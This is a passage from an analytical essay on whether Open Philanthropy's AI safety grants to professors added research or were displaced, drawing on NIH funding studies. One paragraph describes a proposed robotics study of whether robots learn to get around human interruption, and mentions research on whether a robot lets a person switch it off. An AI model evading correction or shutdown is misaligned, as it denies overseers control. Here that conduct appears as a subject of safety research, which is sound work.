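The other estimate is about whether the research would have happened without the competition at all, which is what decides whether it was additional. Here Open Philanthropy sorted the projects into groups:

| Group | Projects | Would the work have happened anyway? |
|---|---|---|
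| Particularly likely to help the field grow | 4 | No view given |
| Promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself | 9 | Unlikely |
| Policy and strategy | 6 | Somewhat likely for at least some |
| People and organisations in the effective altruism community | 8 | Somewhat likely, in similar form |
| The Center for Applied Rationality and its summer programme | 2 | No view given |
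| Not placed in any group | 8 | No view given |

(Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many of its members were already worried about AI.)

The last row contains the eight projects left over, because the groups Open Philanthropy listed add up to 29, not 37. Nothing in the review indicates that these are the eight below the funding line. Open Philanthropy had "relatively low confidence" in its judgements of how promising the projects were, because it had not evaluated them in depth. It mostly avoided naming projects, to protect their reputations, so outsiders can't check the sorting.

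In the donor's own records, only nine projects, about a quarter, are explicitly judged unlikely to have happened otherwise. If every project without a stated view was additional too, the count rises to 23, or 62 per cent. The share could be a little higher, since some of the other fourteen, rated "somewhat likely" to have happened anyway, may also have been additional.

We can probably learn little about machine learning professors from those fourteen projects. They involved policy work and people already committed to the cause, who would have worked on AI risk without this donor. Open Philanthropy had a different worry about academics. After eighteen months of watching for possible relabelling, it had become "somewhat more concerned" about proposals that nominally address AI safety but in practice continue work the researchers would have done anyway.

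The admission deserves some weight because it was awkward to make. Daniel Dewey, who contributed to the review, had helped the institute run the competition before he became Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk, so he had good reason to hope it had gone well. But Open Philanthropy gave no examples or count, so readers can't tell whether the worry was based on two projects or fifteen.

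### Sixty thousand dollars a year

Open Philanthropy was also surprised by how cheap many of the projects were, and planned to find out why. Many ran for three years on an average of about $60,000 a year, less than it would expect one graduate student to cost.

Part of the answer is in its own 2015 account of the competition. The institute had told finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 stood a better chance, and it capped overhead at 15 per cent. A $60,000 grant with 15 per cent overhead leaves about $52,000 for research, roughly four fifths of what the University of North Carolina lists for a student before overhead. (That is a 2023 price, so the money would have gone somewhat further in 2015.)

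A professor can't start a new student's project on the average grant budget alone. She can add other funding she has, in which case the grant produces more safety research than it pays for. Or she can use it to cover part of an existing employee's salary, and that person will probably continue much the same work. The average budget is consistent with both uses, which have opposite implications for how much research the grants added.

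The institute issued its multi-year awards as a series of one-year grants because of how it received its own funding. This made it even harder for some recipients to plan hires or get their universities to approve them. A professor who cannot promise a student a second year of funding is more likely to spend the money on people already in her group.

Small budgets probably also influenced who stayed in the competition. Open Philanthropy spoke to several applicants who considered withdrawing because the sums hardly justified the effort. They stayed in, but some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between rounds, and deep learning ended up somewhat under-represented. The competition may therefore have missed many of the professors for whom displacement is the biggest concern, since someone with plenty of company money has little reason to apply for $60,000.

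### The applicants who lost

By the time of the review, the institute had reported 43 peer-reviewed papers from its grantees and 87 workshops they had organised or attended. That is a little over one paper per project in eighteen months. Open Philanthropy claimed only a small share of the credit for its grant, because the competition would have gone ahead without it.

The review did not estimate how many of the 43 papers would have appeared without the competition, and it lacked the information to do so. More than 250 applicants were turned down, some of whom must have lost narrowly. The competition added little if they went on to write almost as many safety papers as the winners, and a lot if they returned to other subjects. The review did not follow up these applicants, so it has no comparison group. It relies on the judgement of people who knew the projects, which is worth something, but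 they had to guess what would have happened without the competition.

The competition may have had an effect outside the laboratories it funded. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who co-wrote one of the most widely used AI textbooks, argued for putting language similar to the institute's into an NSF call for proposals. An NSF official had contacted him partly because of an open letter the institute had published, though Open Philanthropy did not know whether the competition played a part. If a private grant can get a government agency interested in a subject, it can affect professors who never receive the donor's money, but it also makes the donor's next grant easier to replace.

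### Percy Liang

The 2017 faculty grants were larger and much more personal. Liang's was more than five times the competition's $60,000 a year. In *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, a talk to effective altruists, Dewey (2017) said Open Philanthropy took a hands-on approach to academics because its interests were "a little bit unusual" and hard to communicate. He preferred to spend time with professors and their students and work out what they could usefully do.

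Open Philanthropy paid Liang for some of that time. Its *Stanford University — Percy Liang Planning Grant* records that he received $25,000 in March 2017, two months before the main award, to take a substantial part in the discussions about whether to make it. At under 2 per cent of the eventual sum, this was a cheap way for a donor to learn what a professor actually cares about. A donor worried about relabelling might still have mixed feelings, because the professor also learns the donor's interests before writing the proposal.

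Open Philanthropy then asked Liang to describe the problems he "currently plans to work on". Taken literally, this meant the research he would do anyway, but he answered knowing that a grant was at stake. His list included robustness, uncertainty, verifying that a machine learning system meets its designers' specifications, and giving a system its goals in ordinary language. He was to start with some of these, and the grant did not commit him to any particular one.

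The conditions for renewal suggest that Open Philanthropy expected the grant to change what Liang's laboratory worked on. It thought the most likely reason for not renewing would be that Liang decided alignment research, the study of how to get AI systems to pursue what people intend, was not a good fit for him or his students. Open Philanthropy probably wouldn't have named that as the main risk if it had thought Liang would do this research anyway. This doesn't show that the grant changed the laboratory's work, but it is evidence against the idea that Open Philanthropy knowingly paid for work already under way.

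The funder planned a detailed conversation with Liang about every six months and perhaps an informal one every month. Its planned questions were how the research was going, whether the team had new views or priorities, and what other help the funder could offer. None covered the rest of Liang's lab, where any displacement would show up.

### Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues

Open Philanthropy knew that money was not scarce in Montreal. It thought the institute's ability to use more was "somewhat limited", so it asked the professors how much they could use productively on safety. Bengio said $400,000 a year, and Joelle Pineau and Doina Precup said $200,000 a year between them. Open Philanthropy granted both sums in full.

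This was a sensible precaution against giving a rich laboratory money it didn't need. It is a weaker test of whether a grant produces additional research, because a professor can use $400,000 productively on work he would otherwise have paid for from another account. In the budget theory, a restriction binds only when it pushes a professor's spending on safety above what he would choose himself, and a donor who gives no more than he asks for is unlikely to do that.

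A more favourable reading is that the grant paid for safety research that would not otherwise have happened. Bengio's institute had a great deal of money in 2017. If he could have used another $400,000 a year on safety research but hadn't found it from existing funds, he presumably preferred to spend those funds on other things or was not free to move them. Which reading is right depends on how much safety research his group was already doing, and Open Philanthropy did not publish that figure.

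Open Philanthropy set an unusually specific condition for renewal. It would probably not renew the grant if Bengio spent half or more of the money on directions it did not find particularly promising. He could therefore spend nearly $200,000 a year on such directions and still have a reasonable chance of another grant. The test covered only Open Philanthropy's own money, so it could not detect displacement.

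### Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan

Open Philanthropy wrote only a few sentences about the Berkeley gifts, but it also published the professors' proposal, *An Empirical Exploration of AI Safety*. Levine and Dragan planned to study what real robots do when engineers give them goals that don't quite capture what the engineers want. For example, a robot told to deliver a container of liquid might empty it first because that makes the delivery easier. The professors would set up tasks like this and look for ways that ordinary people could correct the robot. They would also stop or guide robots mid-task to see whether the robots learned to get around the interference.

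The experiments with deliberately flawed goals look like the part most likely to have depended on the gifts, though this is a rough guess. The learning robots were not new. Levine and Dragan said they would build on ongoing work, which had already produced robots that taught themselves to push objects and avoid obstacles, and they expected to make these considerably more capable in the first year. Many of the remedies were not new either. Levine had published since 2010 on inverse reinforcement learning, a way for machines to infer goals from human behaviour, and Dragan had recently co-written three papers on safety, including one about whether a robot would let a person switch it off.

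All fifteen papers in the proposal's reference list had Levine or Dragan as an author. The two professors cited these papers to show that they could do the proposed research, as any applicant would, but the list is also evidence that they might have done some of it without the grant. A donor who wanted to pay only for research that wouldn't happen otherwise would look for a professor who had never worked on the subject, but would then have less evidence that the professor could do it well.

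Dragan was also already receiving safety money from the same donor. In 2016 Open Philanthropy recommended $5,555,550 over five years to launch Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and she was among the researchers who joined him. If the centre's money could only go on safety, she could not have moved it to ordinary robotics when the 2017 gifts arrived. But she could have used the gifts to pay a student the centre was funding, and the centre could then have spent that money on someone else's safety research. This should concern a donor much less than money moving to ordinary robotics.

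Open Philanthropy looked more closely at what would happen without its money when it considered Russell's centre. It listed his other funding as about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from the US military's research agency DARPA, and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity. It understood that he had already committed most of this, or soon would, and that he would not announce such a centre without substantial new money. He had also applied to the NSF for roughly $7 million to $10 million. Winning that grant would have weakened the case for a private one, but Open Philanthropy decided not to wait for the NSF's answer.

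Open Philanthropy also recorded a forecast. It gave a 50 per cent chance that two years later the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and would have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers. Its own grant supplied $1.1 million a year, more than half of the spending target. The forecast was about whether the centre would thrive, and a centre can thrive on research that its members would have done separately. To judge displacement, an outsider needs a list of the recipient's other funds and how far the recipient has committed them, and Open Philanthropy published no such list for any of the three faculty grants.

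### The case for leaving topics open

All three grants allowed the professors to change direction. Open Philanthropy had doubts about what would work. It had disagreements with Liang, and its own advisers disagreed with each other about his plans. It particularly wanted Bengio's students to be free to follow up their own ideas and to talk to other safety researchers about what was worth doing. A fixed list of topics from 2017 might also have become outdated over four years, because the field moves so fast.

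Open Philanthropy also had a diplomatic reason not to push particular lines of research. Its co-founder Karnofsky warned in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, his 2016 outline of its plans, that doing so without the support of leading machine learning researchers could lead people to take work on AI risk less seriously. Professors at this level don't need to accept instructions from a foundation, and the best of them might have refused.

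These are good reasons, but they depend heavily on the donor's judgment of the professor. Open Philanthropy was "highly confident" that Liang shared its interests and values. If it was right, a loose restriction did little harm, because he would spend any money the grant freed on things the donor also wanted. But a professor who shares the donor's values is also more likely to do some of the work without the grant. If Open Philanthropy was wrong about Liang, the terms of the grant did little to keep him working on AI safety. Flexible terms therefore carry the least risk with the professors who least need a restriction, and a donor who can't identify those professors in advance will sometimes pay for ordinary machine learning.

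Dewey said that when Open Philanthropy brought grantees and potential grantees together for a workshop, they quickly took up the alignment problem. They explored ideas "closely related to the fields that they were working on before", though from an angle closer to what he thought the problem might need. It was also easier than he expected to find common ground between what professors could do well and what the donor wanted. This could mean that the field was ready to change, or that professors can find a safety angle on most things. Dewey's account probably gives some support to both readings. Approaching existing work from a new angle is more than relabelling it, but it is a smaller change than the phrase "three students' worth of safety research" suggests.

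### Aims that don't need extra papers

Open Philanthropy wanted the Liang grant to do more than produce papers. Its stated aims were to train younger researchers, make progress on technical problems, and establish AI safety as a field. Karnofsky had said that supporting a growing field could be worthwhile even if the particular research was not useful, though he thought the plan would work best if people were doing good and plausibly useful work.

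The third aim depends least on whether the grant changed Bengio's own research. Even if he had used the money entirely for work his group would have done anyway, a student elsewhere would still have heard that one of the best-known people in deep learning had a grant for AI safety, and might have concluded that it was a respectable thing to study. That endorsement could have been worth more than a few papers to a donor that thought machine learning offered researchers little incentive to engage with these risks.

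A grant's value for training researchers depends more on what the money changes. Open Philanthropy expected a lot from Bengio's laboratory because so many talented researchers pass through it before moving to other universities and companies. But if the grant paid for a student who was already writing a safety thesis, the field gained nobody. If the student only retitled a thesis, the field gained someone who may leave as soon as the funding ends. From 2018 Open Philanthropy also funded doctoral students directly through a fellowship. This bypassed the professor's budget, but the money could still go to students who were already working on safety or who only retitled their theses.

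Dewey hoped to track the growth of the field, since nobody could measure the effect on AI risk. That is better than measuring nothing, but a count of people who say they work on AI safety goes up whether professors change their research or only relabel it.

### What happened at renewal

Open Philanthropy renewed Liang's grant with $1.5 million over three years. That is $500,000 a year, about 50% more per year than the first grant. Under the criteria Open Philanthropy set in 2017, the renewal implies that its advisers thought well of his work and plans and that his research programme was bringing students into the field. In its public explanation, which is only a few lines long, Open Philanthropy repeated its hopes for technical progress and training but did not describe what the first $1.3 million had achieved.

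The renewal does show that Liang had not lost interest, which had been the donor's main fear. This is mildly favorable evidence about the first grant, which may have helped to create that interest. But a professor who has come to care about a subject will look for ways to fund it, so the better the first grant worked, the more of the second might go to research he would have found money for anyway.

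Bengio's award came up for a decision in 2020, but the outcome is unclear. Open Philanthropy made a separate grant to Mila, but does not seem to have presented it as a continuation. It also didn't describe its $775,000 gift to Dragan's laboratory in 2025 as a renewal. It gave the money to support a laboratory that helps AI agents "work with, around, and in support of people", which fairly describes everything the laboratory does. If the gift agreement was equally broad, it hardly restricted the laboratory's work.

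Open Philanthropy may know much more than it has published. In *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018*, Karnofsky reported that staff had completed an internal review of the impact of its AI grants and the lessons learned, and that a public summary might follow. He also put its AI giving for 2017 at about $40 million, of which $30 million went to OpenAI. The Stanford and Berkeley grants made up only $2.8 million of the total, so staff may have reviewed them less closely than larger grants.

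### Paying for a named product

Some of Open Philanthropy's later grants to professors were for more specific work. It invited proposals for benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for measuring what an AI system can do. It wanted to measure how close language model agents, which use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks, could get to doing consequential real-world work.

Liang again received the largest of the Stanford grants, $2,937,000 for a benchmark of agents' cybersecurity capabilities, more than twice his original award. Open Philanthropy also gave Stanford $880,000 over two years to test how well language models generate research ideas. Graham Neubig at Carnegie Mellon University received $547,452 for a benchmark of web-based tasks that software engineers, managers and accountants do at work. Koushik Sen's team at Berkeley received $739,866 for a software engineering benchmark.

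It is much easier to tell whether a professor has done the funded work when the grant is for a product rather than a field. The donor can check whether the cybersecurity benchmark exists, and a professor can't easily present a paper on image recognition as a set of hacking exercises. The donor had also chosen the kind of product before it knew who would apply, so it was less likely to be funding a project that a particular professor had already planned. A grant as large as Liang's is also hard to offset by moving other money away from the same work.

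But some applicants will have had a benchmark in mind when they saw the call, and they can write the most convincing proposals at short notice. A delivered benchmark proves that the team did the work, which was seldom in doubt with the 2017 grants either. The donor also gives up most of what it had valued in those grants, because a student hired to build a test of accounting tasks has less freedom to discover that another problem matters more. Some of these benchmarks may not even count as safety research, since they measure what agents can do, which people trying to build more capable agents also want to know.

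Open Philanthropy evidently liked the approach, because it issued another call, *Improving capability evaluations for AI governance*, with a deadline in April 2025. The call offered between $200,000 and $5 million per grant for harder benchmarks relevant to global catastrophic risks, better evaluation methods and better outside access to models. The smallest grant would be slightly larger than the average project's total funding in the 2015 competition.

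Unlike the invitations of 2017, for which Dewey chose professors through months of conversation, an open call also produces a list of similar professors who wanted the money and didn't get it. A donor who kept in touch with them could find out how many built their benchmarks anyway.

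## Natural experiments: what one more grant adds to a laboratory

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, keeps records of the applicants it rejects. Economists have used these records to find out how much those applicants published afterwards and whether they found other funding.

Most of this work concerns the R01, the NIH's standard multi-year project grant, which is similar in size to a safety grant. In one sample of junior scientists from 1990 to 2005, R01s averaged $1.3 million over five years, close to the total of Percy Liang's first award from Open Philanthropy (though a dollar bought more in the 1990s).

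### The near-miss comparison

A *near-miss comparison* estimates a grant's effect by comparing applicants who barely won with applicants who barely lost. This avoids most of the bias in comparing all winners with all losers, which exaggerates the effect because better researchers win more often and would have published more anyway. Reviewers score each application, and the NIH generally funds those with the best scores first until the money runs out. Nobody knows beforehand where the cutoff will fall, so applicants just above and just below it are probably about equally good. If the two groups go on to publish different amounts, the grant is the likely reason.

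*The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2007) applied this method to 54,742 R01 applications from 18,135 researchers between 1980 and 2000. The line did not fully determine who got a grant, because NIH officials sometimes funded applications out of order and rejected applicants could revise and resubmit. About 24 per cent of the applications that missed the line eventually won funding. Jacob and Lefgren therefore treated a good score as only raising the chance of a grant. For example, if crossing the line raised that chance by 50 percentage points and output by half a paper, they would estimate that a grant adds one paper.

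The average R01 in their sample was worth $1.7 million. Unsuccessful applicants published about 14 papers in the next five years, and a grant added about one more, a gain of 7 per cent. The near-miss estimate was 0.85 papers, with a margin of error from a loss of one paper to a gain of nearly three. A comparison of all the applicants, adjusted for their scores and publication records, gave an estimate of 1.18 papers. The journal version, *The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity* (2011), also reports a gain of one paper.

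The true effect probably lies between these two estimates. The broader one is likely to be too high, because scores and CVs don't capture everything that makes a researcher good. The near-miss estimate may be too low, because the narrow winners had published 5.5 fewer papers than the narrow losers in the ten years before they applied, a gap the grant cannot have caused. But even the top of the margin of error is a gain of only about a fifth.

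Each grant produced 1.18 extra papers, so the NIH paid about $1.4 million per extra paper. Rejected applicants wrote 14 papers without the grant, so the usual cost of a biomedical paper is lower.

### Where the losers found money

The gain may be small because more money does little for researchers who already publish so much. Jacob and Lefgren can't rule this out, but they also suggest that rejected applicants find money elsewhere. They describe a market with many funders, all of whom want to support the most productive work and can see how good each researcher is and how much money she already has. If one funder rejected a good researcher, another would make up the difference. A single funder's choice of recipient would then have little effect, even if research funding as a whole had a large one.

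This holds only if the funders want the same things. A funder with an unusual interest changes a laboratory's work more, because no one else is ready to pay for that research. In 2017, a safety donor could change much more by funding research on whether a robot would let people switch it off than by funding robustness, which was already a common topic.

Jacob and Lefgren found that an R01 reduced a researcher's NSF funding by about $22,000 over five years, or a little over one cent per dollar of R01. An R01 probably displaces at least this much funding overall, since the NSF is only one of many places a researcher can apply.

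Jacob and Lefgren also read the acknowledgements in two papers by each of a sample of 500 researchers who had applied to three of the NIH's institutes. The average paper listed 2.45 sources of funding. Papers by losing applicants were less likely to mention the NIH but no less likely to mention at least one funder. The difference in the total number of funders was too small to distinguish from chance. Jacob and Lefgren conclude that co-authors, smaller funders and universities keep a researcher's best projects going when she doesn't get a grant. The project she gives up is probably a marginal one that no co-author with money wanted to join.

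This evidence is suggestive, but acknowledgements list funders without amounts, so a small equipment grant counts as much as an R01. Projects that ended for lack of money may also have left no papers.

*Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) tracked funding more directly, comparing 561 junior scientists who narrowly won an R01 between 1990 and 2005 with 623 who narrowly lost. Although the grant was worth $1.3 million on average, the losers received only $290,000 less from the NIH over the next five years. In the five years after that, there was no detectable difference. Losers therefore seem to have made up more than three quarters of the grant within five years through other NIH funding.

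Wang and colleagues found no sign that other funders compensated the narrow losers. The narrow winners received more from the NSF than the losers did, which is the opposite of what Jacob and Lefgren found, and the losers did not receive more from other agencies around the world. Career stage may explain some of the disagreement, since established researchers have more contacts and more funders to ask. But Wang and colleagues' results fit poorly with the idea that one funder quickly replaces another, and better with the idea that researchers keep applying to the same funder until they succeed.

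Wang and colleagues estimate that narrowly missing a grant led to a 12.6 per cent chance of disappearing permanently from the NIH system over ten years. Those who stayed published about as many papers as the winners, and 16.1 per cent of their papers in the first five years were among the most cited 5 per cent in their field, compared with 13.3 per cent for the winners. For junior scientists, the grant apparently affected who stayed more than how much the remaining researchers published.

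### Displacing or attracting other funders

Government agencies and companies also fund the professors whom safety donors support, so it matters whether one funder's money displaces or attracts another's. A grant can displace other money if the professor then applies for less, or if other funders see less need to support her. For example, Open Philanthropy might have seen less need to fund Stuart Russell if he had already won his NSF grant.

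A grant could also attract more money, because other funders can see that somebody has examined the researcher's plans and liked them, and because it pays for results she can describe in her next application. In Jacob and Lefgren's near-miss comparison, R01 winners received $649,000 more from the NIH than losers in the sixth to tenth years after applying. Wang and colleagues found no such advantage among junior scientists in that period, though their winners attracted more NSF money early on.

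The results conflict for both the NSF and the NIH, so it would be unwise to assume that a new grant usually displaces other funding or usually attracts more. Both funders are public agencies, and neither study separates out company gifts, so the studies don't show whether a technology company gives less to a professor who already has a safety grant. Companies often want access to a professor's students and ideas, and another funder's grant doesn't obviously reduce that interest.

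### Recipients with fewer alternatives

If unsuccessful applicants do well because they find other money, a grant should achieve more when other money is hard to find. The NIH's postdoctoral fellowships offer one test. A postdoc has usually just finished a PhD and has no grants of her own, so the fellowship is likely to be her main or only funding. Jacob and Lefgren (2011) found in *The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity* that a fellowship led to about one additional paper over five years, an increase of 20 per cent. Their 2007 paper found that a fellowship raised the likelihood of publishing at all by 11 per cent.

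The percentages make the contrast with the R01 look larger than it is. Both awards added about one paper, but unsuccessful fellowship applicants published only 4.6 papers. The awards differed more in cost. In 2003, a fellowship paid $35,000 to $50,000 a year for up to three years, plus a payment to the host institution, so the extra paper cost the NIH roughly a tenth as much as it did with an R01.

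*The Impact of Postdoctoral Fellowships on a Future Independent Career in Federally Funded Biomedical Research* found that, among people who applied for fellowships between 1996 and 2008, receiving one also raised the chance of later winning an R01 by 4.6 to 6.1 percentage points.

The Research Council of Norway, a government agency, is the country's main research funder in every discipline, so even senior researchers there have few alternatives. *The Impact of Research Grants on Publications and Patents Across Disciplines* (Adda, Oliboni and Ottaviani, 2023) uses a near-miss comparison in Norway and estimates that a grant added 5.14 articles in the second to fourth years after the application. Unfunded applicants published 9.07 on average, so the gain was 57 per cent, about eight times the American figure.

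The Norwegian estimate may be too high. In a simple comparison, funded applicants published only about three more articles than unfunded ones, and the true effect is probably smaller because the Council tends to choose researchers with stronger records. The grant might help people near the funding line more than others. But Adda and colleagues also lacked full information about which panel judged each application, so they had to approximate where the line fell. Even a gain of two or three articles would be much larger, relative to what researchers published without a grant, than the gain Jacob and Lefgren found.

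The most extreme case is an emergency programme that supported more than 28,000 Soviet scientists after the USSR collapsed, when they had almost no other source of funding. Adda and colleagues report that, in a near-miss study by Ina Ganguli, these grants more than doubled publications and led scientists to stay in science.

Elsewhere the results are more mixed. In Chile, grants increased the number of publications but not their quality. A Dutch programme for applied research had no detectable effect on output when it accepted proposals from all disciplines, but its calls on particular themes raised output. In Luxembourg, *The Long Term Effect of Research Grants on the Scientific Output of University Professors* (2021) found a gain similar to the one or two extra papers reported in other studies, but the gain disappeared about five years after the grant. These programmes differ in too many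 ways to attribute their different results to the availability of other funding alone.

American research grants have also become harder to win since the period Jacob and Lefgren studied. According to ITIF's *US Brain Drain Threatens Scientific and Biopharmaceutical Leadership* (2025), the NIH awarded 24 per cent fewer R01s in 2025, or 1,319 fewer than expected. A researcher who narrowly misses an R01 today is less likely to win the next one, so an R01 probably adds more to her laboratory than it did in the 1990s.

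### When one grant pauses

Papers show only slowly and indirectly whether money moves within a laboratory. Two studies instead tracked laboratories' spending and staff when one of their grants lapsed briefly. An R01 usually lasts four or five years, and the researcher must then win a renewal. Sometimes she wins it but the money arrives late, because Congress has not passed a budget or the NIH asked her to revise the application.

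*Science, interrupted* (Tham, 2023) used accounting records from US universities to compare laboratories whose renewal money arrived more than 30 days late with those whose money arrived on time. The method, *difference-in-differences*, compares the change over time in the affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group. Every laboratory in the study eventually got its renewal, so the comparison does not mix late grants with rejected ones.

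At the lowest point, laboratories with a single R01 spent 96 per cent less than laboratories whose money had arrived on time, and their total spending over 16 months was 52 per cent lower. In the month after the old grant expired, they paid 87 per cent fewer people from their NIH grants.

In laboratories with several R01s, spending stayed stable when one had a funding gap. If a laboratory had two R01s of equal size and could not move money between them, a gap in one should have cut its spending by about half. Tham concludes that there is "fungibility across research grants". The fungibility was not perfect, because these laboratories still paid 22 per cent fewer people in the month after a grant expired.

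This is the closest anyone has come to measuring how money moves within a laboratory. The result is a little surprising, because an R01 is a sponsored project award and should be spent on its project. A professor can probably move salaries between two such awards if their projects overlap and the same postdoc can legitimately work on both. The budget theory assumed that money from other funders' safety awards cannot move. If Tham is right, some of it can, and a new safety grant could displace more than the theory predicts.

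Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, linked the same kind of university records to US tax data to follow about 4,200 people in 600 laboratories with one R01 and 13,500 people in 1,200 laboratories with several. In the single-R01 laboratories, a late renewal raised the probability of having no job in the United States by 3 percentage points, a relative increase of about 40 per cent. The increase lasted at least five years. About half of the additional people without US jobs seem to have left the country.

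The interruptions hurt students and postdocs most, raising their probability of having no US job by 6.1 percentage points, while professors' jobs were unaffected. People who stayed in US employment earned 20 per cent less than similar people whose laboratories had not been interrupted. In laboratories with several R01s, the effects on jobs and earnings were close to zero, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out large effects.

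Tham and colleagues also interviewed six researchers who had been through a funding gap. All six said it was important to have another grant, preferably a second R01, so that they could move salaries onto it if necessary. The researchers who moved money were mostly trying to keep their teams together. A professor who moves her existing safety student onto a new safety grant is also moving a salary between grants, though for a different purpose.

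Both studies have weaknesses. The NIH does not delay grants at random, and it may renew the projects it likes best sooner. Tham could see spending from NIH grants but not from company gifts or the university's own funds. However, laboratories with one R01 would probably not have cut so many staff if they had had much other money.

A gap in funding also differs from a permanent loss. A professor with two grants can spend the second faster for three months and make up the difference when the first is renewed. If it were never renewed, she would run out of money and somebody would have to leave. The studies therefore show that a well-funded laboratory can get through a short interruption, but not that it could do without one of its grants for four years.

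The movement in these laboratories may not have changed what they studied, either. A postdoc whose salary moves from one R01 to another may keep working on the same experiment. The gap studies show that a professor can displace safety research, but not how often she would choose to.

Tham found no detectable effect of the gaps on publications, even in laboratories with one R01. Researchers may have used the time to write up old results, or universities may have covered some of the costs. Paper counts may also be too crude to reflect even a severe cut in spending. If so, the gain in Jacob and Lefgren's study could be small partly because paper counts respond weakly to money, and not only because rejected applicants easily find other funding.

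### From biomedicine to machine learning

A machine learning professor with company gifts resembles the laboratories that held several R01s more than those that held one. She may be able to move money even more easily than they could, because gifts are easier to move than federal money, which makes up most of the funding of biomedical laboratories with federal grants, according to evidence that Tham cites. A computer science laboratory that depends on a single NSF award is more like a laboratory with one R01, and a safety grant could determine whether its students stay.

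Jacob and Lefgren found that R01s had a larger effect in the biological sciences than in the physical or social sciences. They suggest that this is because biologists need expensive equipment. Machine learning researchers now need expensive equipment too, but they can sometimes get computing directly from a company, so the comparison is uncertain. Jacob and Lefgren's check of acknowledgements would also be hard to repeat in machine learning, because Gnewuch and Ruas found that 53 per cent of papers at machine learning conferences named no funder. Only 17 per cent of the biomedical papers that Jacob and Lefgren found reported no funding.

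Near-miss studies cover applicants whom reviewers ranked close to the funding cutoff, but Open Philanthropy sought out the professors it funded in 2017. If Yoshua Bengio had lost a grant, he could probably have replaced it faster than a typical NIH applicant could. This suggests that the grants added less to the total budgets of laboratories like his than an R01 adds to the budget of a laboratory near the cutoff.

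The biggest difference is that the NIH wants biomedical research, which covers nearly everything its applicants publish, while a safety donor wants to increase the share of a laboratory's work that is about safety. A professor who receives a safety grant could publish the same number of papers as she would have without it, but switch half of them from computer vision to safety. She could also publish five more papers, all about vision. So Jacob and Lefgren's 7 per cent does not mean that 7 per cent of a safety grant is additional.

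Their idea about replacement money is still useful because the budget theory assumed that a laboratory's other income would be the same with or without the safety grant. Suppose that a professor who did not get the Stanford-sized grant of $334,400 a year would have replaced three quarters of it, roughly the share replaced by applicants who narrowly missed NIH funding. The table shows how much additional safety spending the donor would then get in each of the earlier invented laboratories with $2.0 million a year from other sources and no fixed safety awards.

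| Share spent on safety by choice | No replacement | Three quarters replaced with unrestricted money | Three quarters replaced with another safety award |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | $50,160 | $12,540 | $12,540 |
| 5% | $234,400 | $221,860 | $83,600 |

In the laboratory with a 15 per cent share, the restriction doesn't bind, and replacement money of either kind removes three quarters of an already small effect. In the laboratory with a 5 per cent share, the effect depends on who would have replaced the grant. If a technology company would have sent a gift, the professor would have spent nearly all of it on other subjects, so the grant loses very little of its effect. If another safety donor would have stepped in, most of the safety work would have happened anyway. Replacement by another safety donor is more likely now than in 2017.

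When a professor accepts one safety grant and therefore doesn't apply for another, the second donor can fund someone else. The additional safety research may then take place in a laboratory unknown to the first donor, and it would count against the grant in a comparison of winners with losers. Jacob and Lefgren similarly note of the NIH that, if the total supply of research money is fixed, an agency can increase the amount of research in the country while making little difference to any one applicant. But if the award the professor passed up came from a general NSF programme, the next applicant in line may well work on something other than safety, such as image recognition.

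## Does targeted money change the subject or only the description?

The near-miss studies mostly count papers, but a safety donor cares more about their topics. Some economists have compared the text of scientists' papers with the text of the calls for proposals they answered. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) applies this method to NIH records and estimates that it takes a lot of money to get a scientist to change topic even slightly.

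Most NIH applicants propose their own projects, but the agency also issues targeted calls that each set aside money for a fairly narrow subject. Myers explained in a 2019 summary of his work that each call offered roughly $2 million to $3 million for a subject such as brain tumours in children or therapy for opioid abuse. NIH officials told him they used the calls to fill "portfolio gaps", areas where the agency had no active grants. A donor paying for AI safety in 2017 had much the same aim.

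### Measuring a change of topic

To measure how far a scientist would have to move, Myers compared each call with her past papers. He used an algorithm that the US National Library of Medicine uses to find related articles. It scores a pair of documents by adding up, over every topic they could share,

weight of the topic in one document × weight of the topic in the other

A topic gets more weight if it appears often in the document and in few other documents. A shared topic that appears in one document in 10,000 adds 100 times as much to the score as an equally prominent one that appears in one document in 100. So two papers about dengue count as close, but two papers that both mention cells may not.

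In an appendix, Myers illustrates the scale with a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine on rhesus monkeys. If she next tested a dengue vaccine on rhesus monkeys, she would be staying closer to her old work than the average NIH applicant does. Switching to a DNA vaccine against a monkey immunodeficiency virus would be an average move, and switching to a new method for monitoring genetic changes in viruses would be a longer one. Each step is about one standard deviation. None of these moves would look like a change of field to an outsider. A similar step in machine learning might be from making image classifiers cope with blur to making them cope with deliberate attacks, though this is a guess.

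### What it costs to move a scientist

Myers paired each scientist with every funding call she could have entered, about 20 million pairs in all. About one pair in 1,800 resulted in an application. Those who applied were mostly already working on something close to the call's subject. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1 per cent for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect on whether a scientist applied as being at the 80th percentile.

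More money also attracted applicants, but much less than similarity did. In Myers's robustness checks, a one standard deviation increase in similarity raised the chance of applying three to six times as much as a one standard deviation increase in the money on offer.

Comparing the two effects shows how much more money it takes to draw scientists away from their current work. If a call one step further from a scientist's work loses as many applicants as a fourfold increase in money would gain, then it takes a fourfold increase to make up for that step. Myers had to allow for competition, because a generous call attracts rivals, who make it less attractive to everyone else. He used how close scientists' work was to each call to predict how many would enter, and took that prediction as a measure of the competition they expected. This adjustment raised the estimated pull of money by 70 to 90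 per cent, so without it scientists would have looked even harder to move.

The estimated price of getting scientists to change subjects may still be somewhat too high. The NIH used the calls partly for neglected subjects, which scientists may have avoided for reasons other than distance from their past work. A subject might be unfashionable or hard to publish on, for example. If so, part of the money was needed because the subjects were unpopular, rather than because they were new to the scientists. A safety donor in 2017 would have had to pay that part too.

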